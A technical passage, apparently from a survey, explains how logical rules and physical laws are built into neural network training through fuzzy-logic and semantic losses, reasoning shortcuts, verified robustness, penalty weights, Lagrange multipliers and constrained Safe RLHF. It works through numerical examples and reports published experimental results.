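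The DL2 experiments used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The classes "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman" form a group, and the rule is that the group's total probability must be either below ε or above 1 − ε. If ε = 0.05 and the total is 0.6, it is 0.55 above the lower range and 0.35 below the upper one, so the penalty is 0.55 × 0.35 = 0.1925. Gradient descent raises the total because the upper range is closer. There was one such rule for each of 20 groups, and the rules were applied to unlabelled photographs, which made up 60% of the data. Another 20% of the data was labelled. With the rules, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 47.4%, and the share of test images that satisfied them rose from 74.8% to 90.9%.

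Such a penalty can also replace the labels. Fischer and colleagues trained a network to predict how many steps each node in a small graph is from a source node, using only a formula. The formula requires the source to have distance 0, no distance to be negative and no node to be more than one step beyond its neighbour. Predicting 0 everywhere would satisfy these conditions, so the formula also requires nodes to lie exactly one step beyond a neighbour. The network's mean squared error was 0.103, compared with 0.090 for a network trained on the true distances and 0.668 for always predicting 1.

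Other rules apply to a whole region of inputs, for example that a classifier must give the right class a high probability for every image within a small distance of a training image. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so no grid of collocation points can cover the region. Instead, at each training step, DL2 runs gradient descent on the input to find a nearby image that breaks the rule as badly as possible, and then adjusts the network on that image.

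On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this raised the share of inputs that met the rule from 0% to 99.96% without lowering accuracy. Another rule limited how fast the outputs may change as the image changes. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, training with this second rule raised the share of inputs that met it from 0% to 98.6% but lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 81.1%. Training with the search took roughly ten times as long per pass through the data.

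### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, use probability instead of fuzzy truth. They treat each output as the probability that one statement is true, independently of the others. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that truth values drawn at random from these outputs satisfy the rule.

Take the rule "exactly one of three classes is correct", with outputs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Three of the eight possible draws satisfy it:

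- only class 1: 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504
- only class 2: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054
- only class 3: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024

The total is 0.582, so the loss is −ln 0.582 = 0.54. With outputs 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the loss falls to 0.20. Gradient descent on this loss raises the largest output and lowers the other two, which strengthens the network's current prediction. The loss does not depend on the correct class, so it can be computed on images without labels.

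Xu and colleagues added this term to ordinary networks and trained them with labels for only some of the images. They compared them with ladder nets, a specialised design that was then the best method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a set of photographs in ten classes. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Labels | No semantic loss | With semantic loss | Ladder net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
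| MNIST | 100 | 78.5 | 98.4 | 98.9 |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 94.3 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| MNIST | all | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 69.5 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,000 | 80.9 | 89.7 | 86.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | all | 89.9 | 89.8 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 77.1 | 81.8 | 79.6 |

The gains are large when few images are labeled and disappear when all of them are. The CIFAR-10 figures come from a single run, and the ladder net in the CIFAR-10 comparison started from a slightly weaker base network.

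It is less clear how much of the gain comes from logic. Xu and colleagues also tried an older entropy penalty, which rewards confident predictions and contains no rule. With 100 MNIST labels it reached 96.3%, about nine tenths of the improvement from the semantic loss. The semantic loss has a clearer advantage when the rule is complicated, because the entropy penalty has no obvious counterpart for such rules.

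One such task was to predict the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with some connections removed, given 1,600 examples. The model has one output for each connection, and the rule is that the chosen connections form a single path between the two points. The semantic loss raised the share of valid paths from 7.0% to 69.9% and the share of entirely correct answers from 5.6% to 28.5%, though accuracy on individual connections fell slightly, from 85.9% to 83.1%. On another task, predicting how people rank four types of sushi, valid rankings rose from 2.7% to 55.3% and correct ones from 1.0% to 13.6%. Most of the valid rankings were still wrong, because the rule excludes impossible answers but does not identify the right one.

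### Equivalent formulas and exact probabilities

"Exactly one of three" can be written as a formula in two natural ways. One states that at least one class is true and that no two are true together. The other joins the three acceptable cases with OR. The two formulas are equivalent in ordinary logic, but the product operators give them different truth values. With the outputs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first has a truth value of 0.615 and the second 0.542, while the exact probability is 0.582. The values differ because the product operators treat the parts of a formula as independent, although the same outputs appear in several parts, and each formula repeats the outputs differently.

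How a rule is written can decide whether its penalty works at all. For comparison in their MNIST experiment, Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of the exactly-one rule, built on Łukasiewicz-style operators. One was always 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither gave a usable signal. The semantic loss, by contrast, is the same for all equivalent formulas, because it depends only on which draws satisfy the rule.

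DL2 is sensitive to wording too. Writing a requirement twice doubles its penalty and so doubles its weight. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, who checked the properties of several such logics with a proof assistant, discuss a theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas that rules out a perfect AND. It shows that no AND operation on numbers can have all of these properties:

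- "a AND a" equals a.
- Grouping does not matter, so (a AND b) AND c equals a AND (b AND c).
- Improving either part always improves the whole.

Gödel's minimum lacks the last property, because raising the larger of two values does not change the minimum. The product lacks the first property, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The semantic loss avoids the problem by giving up a simple formula for AND, but it requires more computation. With n outputs there are 2ⁿ possible draws, or about 17 million for the 24 connections of the 4-by-4 grid. Xu and colleagues compile the rule once into a circuit of additions and multiplications, and each evaluation then takes time proportional to the circuit's size. The circuit for the exactly-one rule grows only in proportion to the number of classes. Some rules are theoretically hard to compile and may have to be approximated.

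### Denying the premise

The rule "a implies b" holds when a is false or b is true. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by lowering a or raising b, and the gradient determines which it favours. The product version, 1 − a + ab, has derivative b − 1 with respect to a, and derivative a with respect to b. At a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, these are −0.9 and +0.5. Training lowers the confidence in the premise almost twice as strongly as it raises the confidence in the conclusion, so with the raven rule, the network mostly learns that the bird is not a raven.

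Using exact probabilities does not help, because the probability of "not a, or b" for independent a and b is also 1 − a + ab. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of this expression, and taking the logarithm divides the derivatives with respect to a and b by the same number, so their ratio stays the same.

Denying the premise is often correct. Most objects that aren't black aren't ravens, so a classifier that reports a white raven is more likely to be wrong about the raven than about the color. But such corrections carry little information. Van Krieken and colleagues measured this on MNIST, with labels for 1% of the images and rules such as "if two images both show a zero, they show the same digit". With the product operators, only 8% of the gradient went to the conclusions. Of the gradient on the premises, 99% was in the right direction, but two random digits are both zeros only about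 1% of the time, so denying every such premise would do about as well.

The product operators still raised accuracy from 95.2% without rules to 96.5%, the best result among the matched sets of operators. The Gödel operators reached 95.3% and the Łukasiewicz operators 94.9%. This comparison calls for some caution because the penalty weight was 10 for the product operators and 1 for all the others.

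Removing the gradient on the premise does not fix this either. The logicians' version of Gödel's implication never changes the premise, but it raises the conclusion whenever b is below a, even at a = 0.1 and b = 0, where both statements are probably false. In the same experiment, only 11% of its changes to conclusions were in the right direction, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. Accuracy was 95.0%.

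Van Krieken and colleagues propose reshaping the implication with an S-shaped curve, so that the gradient is small where the rule already nearly holds. The many images that are neither ravens nor black then contribute little to the gradient. The researchers found that combinations of operators that no longer obey the usual laws of logic gave the largest improvements.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Often the labels cover only the final answer, and the rule connects that answer to concepts that nobody has labelled. The network must then learn the concepts from the answers. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a car that must stop if the light is red or if there are pedestrians on the road. The training images carry only the labels "stop" and "go". A network that outputs "red light" for every pedestrian gives the right answer each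 time and satisfies the rule. But if someone reused its concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would ignore pedestrians as well.

They call this a reasoning shortcut, defined as a set of learned concepts that fits the labels as well as possible without matching the true concepts. It resembles the trivial answers to physical penalties, but the final answers are correct, so measuring their accuracy does not reveal it.

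They also show how to count the possible shortcuts, by listing every way of replacing the true concepts with other concepts and keeping those for which the rule still gives the correct label on all the training data. For example, suppose the concepts are three bits and the label is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Each of the eight combinations can be replaced by any of the four combinations with the same label, which gives 4⁸ = 65,536 replacements. All of them fit the labels, but only the one that leaves every combination unchanged is correct. More examples do not help, because the count already assumes that the training data contain every combination.

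The architecture can reduce this number. If the same small network processes each of the three bits separately, the only replacements that keep 0 and 1 distinct are leaving every bit unchanged and flipping all three. Flipping all three changes the label, so only the correct concepts remain.

For each method, Marconato and colleagues collected 30 trained networks that fit the labels almost perfectly. On the three-bit task, all the networks had learned shortcuts. On a task of adding two handwritten digits, 83% of networks trained with the semantic loss had learned shortcuts, as had 97% of those that used DeepProbLog, a system that builds the rule into an output layer to guarantee that the answer obeys it. Making the rule a hard constraint therefore does not remove shortcuts. When the researchers made the networks process each concept separately, the rate fell to zero on both tasks.

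This remedy failed when the training data contained only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, each made up of two even or two odd digits. A network trained on these pairs can replace an even pair with an odd pair that has the same sum, such as 4 + 8 with 5 + 7. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall, the networks with the semantic loss scored 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits, even though they processed each digit separately.

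Other remedies worked only in combination. Marconato and colleagues labelled some of the digits, rewarded the network for using all ten digits evenly and made it reconstruct the input image. With all three, DeepProbLog scored 96.2 on the digits, but the semantic loss reached only 47.2. In a separate test on a few digit pairs, training on the sum alone gave digit scores of about zero, while training on both the sum and the product raised them to between 98 and 100. The extra task acts as an additional rule that the concepts must satisfy.

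On real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and four possible actions, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Labelling the concepts raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. Labelling was the only remedy that came close to fixing the concepts there, although the rule was supposed to make labels unnecessary.

Some later work tries to make networks less confident in concepts that the labels cannot determine. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes BEARS, a 2024 method that uses Bayesian uncertainty estimates to detect and reduce shortcuts. It also cites a 2025 result by van Krieken and others that the usual independence assumption prevents a network from expressing this uncertainty correctly.

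Under the exactly-one rule, for example, a network that can't distinguish between two classes might output 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the outputs are independent, the draw satisfies the rule only half the time, and the loss is 0.69. Independent outputs can't represent "one or the other, but not both", so the network can lower the loss only by favouring one class. This pressure helped on unlabelled images, where the network's first guess was usually right. But when several sets of concepts fit the labels equally well, it makes the network confident in one of them for no good reason. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, includes an impossibility result on bounding the risk of shortcuts.

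### Testing the logics with a verifier

Most of the results so far measure accuracy or count the violations that a search happens to find. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) also used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the rule holds for every input in a small region around a test image.

They used it to compare existing logics with their own, Quantitative Linear Logic or QLL. Its values run over all real numbers, and a rule holds if its value is zero or less. OR is a smooth version of the minimum, and AND is a smooth version of the maximum:

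a AND b = (1/p) × ln(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

A larger p brings this closer to the plain maximum. With p = 5, violations of 0.5 and 0.3 combine to 0.56, and the larger one receives 73% of the gradient. Repeating a requirement still changes the value, as the theorem of Varnai and Dimarogonas implies, but only by (ln 2)/p, which is 0.14 here.

The other logics compared included DL2, the fuzzy logics and STL, which Varnai and Dimarogonas adapted from a logic for describing signals over time. For every logic, the researchers searched for the worst nearby input at each training step. They scaled the penalty's weight so that the gradients of the penalty and the data-fit term had similar sizes, and repeated each run with five random seeds. The table gives average percentages for two of the rules. "Search" is the share of test images for which an automated attack found no violation, and "verified" is the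 share for which the verifier proved there was none.

| Rule | Logic | Accuracy | Search | Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No confusion of clothing with footwear (Fashion-MNIST) | none | 87.4 | 35.8 | 19.0 |
| | DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 31.0 |
| | STL | 87.2 | 99.8 | 25.8 |
| | QLL | 85.2 | 99.0 | 87.2 |
| Correct digit keeps the highest score (MNIST) | none | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 10.4 |
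| | Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.0 |
| | Product | 97.6 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
| | STL | 97.7 | 68.5 | 0.0 |
| | QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 46.0 |

The attack results are a poor guide to the verified results. For the digit rule, the attack found violations for only about 5% of the images with the Gödel and product logics, yet the verifier could not prove the rule for any image. The figures near 100% for DL2 in 2019 therefore call for caution, since attacks of this kind are the standard way to measure them. The verified shares are lower bounds, because the verifier stopped after 30 seconds per image. For the digit rule with QLL, it left 30% of the images undecided.

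QLL had the highest verified share for both rules, but it lowered accuracy by one or two points. Results varied widely between random seeds, with standard deviations of 23 points for QLL and 22 for DL2 on the digit rule. On dice images, where the rule was that a classifier must report exactly one of each pair of opposite faces, QLL reached only 14.7%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. DL2 and the fuzzy logics, at 3% to 6%, did no better than training without a penalty. The paper's introduction gives 97.4% for the clothing rule, but its results section gives 87.2%. Flinkow and colleagues describe the experiments as purely demonstrative because the networks and datasets are small.

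A rule without AND or OR gives a clue about why the logics differ. It requires the correct digit's score to stay above a fixed threshold. The verified share was 24.2% for DL2 and 93.4% for both STL and QLL. All three translate the comparison into the same difference, but DL2 cuts it off at zero. Like the hinge on slopes, DL2 therefore gives training no gradient once the rule holds, and the search for bad inputs has none either. In STL and QLL the value continues below zero, so training can build up a margin.

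### Logical penalties for language models

A language model can answer "yes" both to a statement and to its negation. A semantic loss on the probabilities of "yes" to the two statements can penalise this. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to "an albatross is a bird" and 0.6 to "an albatross is not a bird". The probability that exactly one of them is true is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44, so the loss is −ln 0.44 ≈ 0.82. In 2024, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari fine-tuned language models with a semantic loss over facts and rules, and called the resulting models LoCo-LMs.

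A model's answers can be consistent but false. Assigning a probability of 0.1 to "an albatross is a bird" and 0.9 to its negation gives the same penalty as assigning 0.9 and 0.1. A model can also satisfy rules such as "if it is an albatross, it is a bird" by rejecting every premise. Training therefore needs some labelled facts as the data-fit term, in addition to the penalty.

Some losses that were not derived from logic can also be expressed as logical formulas. Developers often train language models on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024), in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, used a generalised semantic loss to translate several losses for such data into logical formulas. One simple loss, which raises the probability w of the preferred answer and lowers the probability l of the other,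 is the semantic loss of the formula "preferred AND NOT other", or −ln(w(1 − l)). Another, ORPO, uses the same formula but counts only the draws in which exactly one of the answers is true.

With w = 0.6 and l = 0.3, the simple loss is −ln 0.42 = 0.87. For ORPO, the probability becomes 0.42/(0.42 + 0.12) = 0.78 and the loss is 0.25. The ORPO loss is therefore fairly low once the preferred answer is clearly ahead, even if its probability is only moderate, while the simple loss is low only if w is also close to 1. Developers usually add a separate data-fit term to losses like ORPO, which compare the two answers within a single model.

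Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method of this kind, also compares the model with a frozen reference model, so it involves four probabilities. Richardson and colleagues calculate that about 4.3 billion different losses can be defined from four such probabilities, and they tested a few new ones in a small case study.

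## Choosing the weight: fixed penalties, sweeps and Lagrange multipliers

Suppose a model consists of a single number u. A measurement gives u = 2, a law requires u = 1, and training minimises

loss = (u − 2)² + λ(u − 1)²

The best value is u = (2 + λ)/(1 + λ), which is 1.5 at λ = 1, 1.1 at λ = 9 and 1.01 at λ = 99. The remaining violation is 1/(1 + λ), so making it ten times smaller takes roughly ten times the weight. The model satisfies the law exactly only in the limit of infinite weight.

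A large weight also makes the loss steeper and therefore harder to minimise. The curvature here is 2(1 + λ), or 4, 20 and 200 for the three weights. Gradient descent becomes unstable when its step size exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so at λ = 99 the step size has to stay below 0.01. This does little harm when fitting one number, but a network also has parameters that affect the fit and hardly affect the penalty. If the curvature for such a parameter is 2, a step size below 0.01 removes less than 2% of its remaining error at each step.

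The classical penalty method raises the weight in stages and starts each stage from the previous solution. *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (Lanzillotta, Albisani and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to neural networks that must meet a requirement on every training example. Its convergence proof requires the weight to grow without limit, and its bound on the number of training steps per stage rises with the weight.

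A Lagrange multiplier avoids the infinite weight by multiplying the violation itself instead of its square:

loss = (u − 2)² + 2(u − 1)

The slope of this loss is 2(u − 2) + 2, which is zero at u = 1. The multiplier has to be 2 to cancel the data-fit term's slope of −2 at that point. It is also the rate at which the squared misfit falls as the value required by the law rises from 1. If the law required 1.1, the squared misfit would fall from 1 to 0.81, a drop of 0.19, which is close to 2 × 0.1.

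The absolute-value penalty from the straight-line example, λ × |u − 1|, works for a related reason. Its weight only has to be at least as large as the multiplier, which is 2 in that example, so the best u is exactly 1 for every λ of 2 or more. In a real problem, though, nobody knows the multiplier before training.

### Trade-offs that no weight reaches

Each value of u gives a pair of numbers, the squared misfit and the squared violation. At u = 1.5 the pair is (0.25, 0.25), and at u = 1.1 it is (0.81, 0.01). At u = 0 it is (4, 1), which is worse than u = 1.5 on both. The Pareto front is the set of pairs in which neither number can be reduced without increasing the other. Here it consists of the pairs for all u from 1 to 2, and each of them except the one at u = 1 is the best answer for some λ.

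Other fronts have points that no λ reaches. On a plot with the misfit on one axis and the penalty on the other, all models with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on λ. Minimising the sum moves this line towards the corner where both terms are zero, until it touches the front for the last time. If the front is convex, it sags towards that corner, and each of its points is the last contact for some slope. If the front is concave, it bulges away from the corner, and the last contact is always at one of its two ends.

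Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed weights with an example of this kind, which they adapted from blog posts by Degrave and Korshunova. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. Take ε = 0.5. Since cos x falls as x grows, the answer is the largest permitted x, which is π/6, where cos x is 0.87. A fixed weight c turns the task into minimising

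cos x + c sin x

This sum equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2, and it is concave between them, so its minimum is always at an end. For c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. For c above 1 it is at 0, where sin x is far below the limit and cos x is at its largest. At c = 1 both ends are minima. The correct Lagrange multiplier for this problem is 0.58, and using it as a fixed weight also puts the minimum at π/2.

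The result depends on what the weight multiplies, and in this sum c multiplies all of sin x, including the part within the limit. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only the violation. If we instead minimise cos x + λ × max(0, sin x − 0.5)², sin x is about 0.53 for λ = 10 and 0.503 for λ = 100, so the solution approaches the constrained answer as the weight grows. But this penalty still skips part of the front. The best x is π/2 until λ reaches about 3.3, where sin x jumps from 1 to about 0.62, and no weight gives a value in between.

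Most penalties for physical laws and logical rules are like this second one, because they are zero when the law or rule holds. Ramirez and colleagues still list PINNs with fixed weights among their examples of bad practice. Their complaint applies less strongly to PINNs than to the sine example. A fixed weight on a squared residual generally leaves some violation, but if training finds the minimum, a larger weight never increases it.

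### Fronts measured for PINNs

In theory, the Pareto front of a PINN for a solvable equation is a single point, because the true solution satisfies both the equation and the initial and boundary values, making both loss terms zero. In practice, training stops short of that point, and a sweep over weights shows the trade-offs that gradient descent can reach.

*On the Pareto Front of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Rohrhofer, Posch and Geiger, 2021) measures such fronts for a cooling rod of length M with thermal diffusivity κ, which sets how fast heat spreads. It multiplies the data-fit term by α and the penalty by 1 − α, and varies α between 0 and 1. The table shows the solution's error at equal weights (α = 0.5) and the shape of the front.

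| Rod length M | κ = 1 | κ = 0.04 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | about 36%, concave | 0.04%, mixed |
| 1 | below 0.015%, mixed | 0.007%, convex |
| 5 | below 0.015%, convex | about 81%, convex |

All six cases are the same problem in different units. Each run covered a time of M²/(2κ), during which the rod cools by the same proportion whatever its length. But the residual is a rate of change, so it scales with κ/M². Compared with the case M = 1 and κ = 1, the squared residual is 625 times larger for the 36% case and about 390,000 times smaller for the 81% case. So α = 0.5 balances the residual against the starting and boundary values very differently in different rows of the table. In the 36% case, the network reduced the residual but not the misfit to the starting and boundary values, and only values of α close to 1 gave accurate solutions. In the 81% case, it learned the starting and boundary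 values but predicted zero in the interior.

Concave fronts made the weight hard to tune. For the short rod with κ = 1, the weights 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 all led to nearly the same point, and 0.99 and 0.999 led to another. A convex front did not guarantee accuracy, as the 81% error shows. Rohrhofer and colleagues found a similar pattern for a steady fluid flow, with an error above 13% at the smallest scale and below 0.7% at the other two. They plotted a single run for each setting, so the exact shapes of the fronts may not be reliable. They advise rewriting the problem in dimensionless form before tuning anything, since the runs with M = 1 behaved well.

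If the data are inaccurate, the true front is no longer a single point, because no solution fits both the data and the equation. *On the Role of Consistency Between Physics and Data* (2026) reports that the fronts moved towards lower values of both losses as the data became more accurate.

### Sweeps

Most practitioners choose λ with a sweep. They train the model at several weights, often spaced by factors of two or ten, and keep the best one. This is a reasonable method if the aim is accurate prediction, because the models can be compared by their error on held-out data. It is more awkward when the model has to meet a particular requirement, because λ sets only the relative weight of the two terms, and the size of the violation is known only after training.

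Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with a digit classifier that may keep at most 50% of its connections. The penalty was the fraction of connections still in use. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5% of them and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. They then repeatedly tried the weight halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between the two that had come closest to 50% from above and below. This gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%, which was within the one-point tolerance, after seven full training runs in total. The choice of weight made little difference to accuracy on the training images, which was at least 99.96% in all seven runs.

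### How training adjusts a multiplier

The Lagrangian method learns the weight during a single run. The builder states the limit ε that some quantity g must not exceed, and the multiplier λ usually starts at zero. Each training step then has three parts:

1. Compute g for the current model and subtract ε to get the violation.
2. Add η times the violation to λ, where η is a step size. If λ becomes negative, reset it to zero.
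3. Take an ordinary gradient step that lowers the data-fit term plus λg.

While g is above the limit, λ rises and the requirement gets more weight. Once g is below the limit, λ falls and the data have more influence on training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for breaking the constraint. For an equality constraint such as u = 1, the multiplier may also be negative. A fixed penalty on g is the special case η = 0.

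In the two-number example with η = 1, suppose training finds the best u after each change of λ. The multiplier goes through 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75 on its way to 2, while u goes through 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 on its way to 1. With a smaller η, training takes longer but reaches the same values. The main practical difference from a fixed penalty is that changing η, within limits, changes how quickly training reaches the answer, whereas changing the penalty's λ changes the answer itself.

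Ramirez and colleagues tested this on a small classification task with two classes and 400 points. The classifier had to give class 0 an average probability of at least 70%, although only half the points belonged to it. They tried the same 20 values (zero and 19 values from 0.0001 to 100) both as fixed penalty weights and as step sizes for the multiplier.

None of the 20 penalty weights came within a percentage point of the 70% target. Weights up to 1 gave at most 54%, and weights of 2.15 or more gave at least 75%. With the multiplier, all 15 step sizes from 0.00215 to 100 reached the target. The five smaller step sizes moved the multiplier too slowly or, at zero, not at all. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier and 74% with a penalty weight of 2.15, which came closest to the target.

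The multiplier settled at 1.83, between two of the weights in the sweep. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer sweep might well find a weight between 1 and 2.15 that hits the target. The experiment therefore shows that the usable range of weights is narrow and the usable range of step sizes is very wide, but not that a weighted sum can't solve the task. Part of the gap in accuracy is also due to the weight of 2.15 overshooting the target by five points, which pushed more class 1 examples into the wrong class.

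The multiplier adds little training time, since step 2 is a single addition for each constraint. Over five runs, the median training time rose by 5.2% for this classifier, from 5.40 to 5.68 seconds, and by 1.6% for the digit classifier, from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes. A sweep of seven runs on the digit classifier would take about 57 minutes.

### Oscillation and the augmented Lagrangian

In the two-number example, η = 4 makes the multiplier alternate between 0 and 4 and u between 2 and 0 indefinitely. Larger step sizes diverge. Real training is more prone to oscillation because the model and the multiplier change at the same time. The multiplier rises for as long as the violation is positive, so it is highest when the model first meets the limit. The model then overshoots, and the multiplier falls only while the model stays on the safe side of the limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network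 for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the instability to this lag between the multiplier and the model's behaviour.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) works through the simplest case, in which one variable is updated to increase the product xy and the other to decrease it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both variables take gradient steps of size 0.1, the pair circles the solution and moves about 0.5% farther from it with each step. The average of all the points is close to the solution, but developers deploy the last model, not the average.

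The plain method also fails on the sine example. With the right multiplier of 0.58, the sum cos x + 0.58 sin x has zero slope at x = π/6, but this point is a maximum (1.15), so gradient descent moves away from it. Ramirez and colleagues saw the plain method either oscillate or stop at an end of the interval, depending on ε.

There are two standard remedies. Damping adds a term that responds to the current violation, so that the weight in use is

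λ + K × (g − ε)

The extra term shrinks as the model approaches the limit and turns negative as soon as the model passes it, which corrects the lag. Engineers call this proportional-integral control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel with introducing a version of it for training safe agents in 2020. With K = 12, Ramirez and colleagues found the right answer to the sine problem at every limit they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

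The other remedy is the augmented Lagrangian, which uses a multiplier and a squared penalty together. For a requirement C = 0 it minimises

data-fit term + λC + (μ/2)C²

and after each round adds μC to λ. In the two-number example with μ = 18, the first round has λ = 0 and gives u = 1.1, the same as a squared penalty with weight 9. The multiplier then rises to 1.8 and the second round gives 1.01. It rises to 1.98 and the third gives 1.001. A squared penalty alone would need a weight of 999 to get that close, with a curvature of 2,000. Here the curvature stays at 20 throughout. In the sine example, the squared term bends the curve upwards near x = π/6, and any μ above about 1.54 turns the top of the curve into a local minimum.

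Ramirez and colleagues cite a proof that the two remedies, proportional-integral updates and the augmented Lagrangian method, are equivalent. Both add a number to choose, K or μ, and the plain method fails on some problems when that number is too small.

### Boundary conditions as constraints

Basir and Senocak (2021), in *Physics and Equality Constrained Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the augmented Lagrangian to PDEs. Their method minimised the average squared residual of the equation and, unlike an ordinary PINN, treated the known boundary and initial values as constraints, with a separate multiplier for each point. The network therefore could not permanently trade an error at the boundary for a smaller residual inside.

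Enforcing the constraints too strongly can produce a network that fits the boundary conditions but does not satisfy the equation. To avoid this, they updated the multipliers only when the violation was above a tiny tolerance and was still more than a quarter of its last recorded size. At each update they also doubled μ, up to a maximum.

They tested their method on Poisson's equation, which describes steady heat flow with sources, using an irregular region and a wavy solution. The average error over five runs was 0.059%, against 12.9% for a PINN with all its weights set to 1. On the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves, they reported an error of 0.042%, against 4.3% for a method that balances the weights automatically using gradients. They used 512 collocation points in the interior, while the gradient-balancing method drew more than five million during training.

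These gaps are large, but the comparisons are imperfect. The PINN's weights were not tuned in the Poisson test, and the Helmholtz figure for the rival method came from an earlier paper with different training settings. The method differs from the textbook version by using squared violations as the constraint C. Basir and Senocak also tried absolute violations, but chose squares because they gave lower errors and were less sensitive to the maximum μ. A squared violation is never negative, so its multiplier can only rise. In the two-number example, a multiplier on (u − 1)² is a growing penalty weight, and u reaches 1 only in the limit. Part of the method's success may therefore come from giving each boundary point its own automatically increasing weight.

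The same formulation is also a sensible way to combine data of different quality. Basir and Senocak estimated two soil constants from the pressure of water in the soil. They treated accurate data as constraints and added inaccurate data to the loss as an ordinary data-fit term. With accurate data alone, the errors in the constants were 2.6% and 1.8%. Adding the inaccurate data, which came from simulations with the wrong constants, reduced the errors to 0.3% and 0.9%.

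### Limits on harm in language models

Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a language model to produce answers that people prefer, with a reward model that predicts those preferences. One reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict, for example when a user asks for help with a crime. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, which gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. It then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit, using a Lagrange multiplier on the cost.

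The original goal was for every answer to meet the limit, but this was hard to enforce, so the final constraint limits only the average. A model can satisfy it by balancing a harmful answer with several very safe ones.

Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human labels, and the answers also became more helpful. The multiplier may not explain all of this improvement, because Dai and colleagues also collected new preference data each round and, from the second round on, added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. Their comparison with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, is better evidence about the multiplier. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights, 1 and 2, still did worse than the multiplier. GPT-4 judged this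 comparison, and seven weights make a coarse sweep.

Later work has tried to make the multiplier more stable. Li and colleagues replaced the current violation in the update with a prediction of the next one, calculated as twice the current violation minus the previous one. If the violation falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the plain method adds 0.3 times the step size to the multiplier, while the new one adds 0.1 times the step size, so the multiplier's growth slows before the model reaches the limit. They proved that the final model converges to the best permitted one in an idealised setting where training can choose any distribution of answers, and to somewhere near it for real networks.

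Their experiment used the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF and deliberately set step sizes large enough to make the plain method unstable. The new method finished within the limit, and the plain one had worse safety. This is a fair test of tolerance to a badly chosen step size, but it is weak evidence of how the new method compares with a well-tuned plain one. The scores also came from the same two models that had guided the training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead uses a formula for the best distribution of answers given a fixed multiplier, so it only has to search for the multiplier, a single number.

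Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) returned to a fixed weight in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. Their hinge penalty applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit, and they proved that a large enough weight λ keeps the excess small. If rewards lie between 0 and R, exceeding the limit by v gains at most R in reward and incurs a penalty of λv, so the best model never exceeds the limit by more than R/λ. Ramirez and colleagues' objection does not apply to this method because it is a violation penalty. The guarantee is for a model that training has fully optimised, and in practice Pandit and colleagues still chose a moderate weight by testing several values.

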